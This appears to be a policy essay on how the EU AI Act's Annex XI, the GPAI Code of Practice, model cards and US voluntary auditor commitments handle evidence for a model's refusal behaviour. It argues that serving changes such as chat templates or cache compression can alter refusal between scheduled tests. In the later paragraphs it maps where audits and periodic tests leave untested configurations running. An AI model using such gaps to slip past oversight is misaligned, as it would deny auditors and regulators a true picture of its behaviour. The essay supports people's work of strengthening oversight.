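Annex XI of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters, the format of inputs and outputs, and the key design choices, including the reasons and assumptions behind them. Providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, must also describe their evaluations and results. Where applicable, they must describe their adversarial testing and how the system's software components fit together.

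Annex XI doesn't name the tokenizer, chat template or cache settings, though a careful developer could describe the first two under several of these headings. It also doesn't explicitly require the developer to connect each test result to the configuration that produced it. The EU AI Act's separate list for high-risk systems, *Annex 4*, also covers key design choices and system architecture, and adds trade-offs in the technical solutions the provider adopted to comply with the Act.

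The EU's code of practice comes closer to what a safety case for refusal would need. Providers can voluntarily use it to meet some of the Act's obligations, according to a statement by its chairs published by the Future of Life Institute. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that may surround a model, and the computing resources available when it runs. These considerations could reasonably include serving choices such as cache compression.

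The code also requires signatories to go through the risk management process before releasing a model with systemic risk and before a significant update, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A developer may not regard a new template or cache policy as a significant update, even if it affects refusal more than a new set of weights would. Signatories also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If those records include an old configuration, they would help investigators reconstruct it.

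In one case, the code allows similar architecture to count as evidence of safety. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluations, but they can claim an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends on comparable benchmark results and similar characteristics, such as architecture. Similar architecture is weak evidence that two models will refuse similarly, because models of the same design can differ greatly between pretraining runs. A provider seeking the exemption could make a better argument by running the same refusal tests on both models.

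Developers' system cards and model cards describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues regard them as an informal version of the records that safety engineers keep. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case also examined the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In that card, Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold for a dangerous ability, models developed before the next regular test would stay below the critical level. Regular testing may suit abilities that grow gradually, but an operator can change a template at any time between tests.

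*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists five main types of safety claim, the materials others would need to evaluate each one, and what developers typically fail to disclose. It treats a claim that a model lacks a worrying ability as relative to a stated set of tests. By the same principle, developers who publish a refusal score would also have to publish the template and settings used to measure it.

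In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire external auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

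The companies' agreement with the White House also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules. But these omissions also matter for refusal, because two auditors could test the same model, one through the public chat service and the other without its system prompt or filters, and reach opposite conclusions. Desai recommends that audit reports state which safeguards the auditor examined and which it left out.

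Other industries have standards, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics, that specify how much evidence a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no equivalent. Desai describes one commercial scheme, AIUC-1, that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests could catch gradual changes, but a company that changed its cache policy the day after a test might run the untested version for three months, unless the change itself required a new test.
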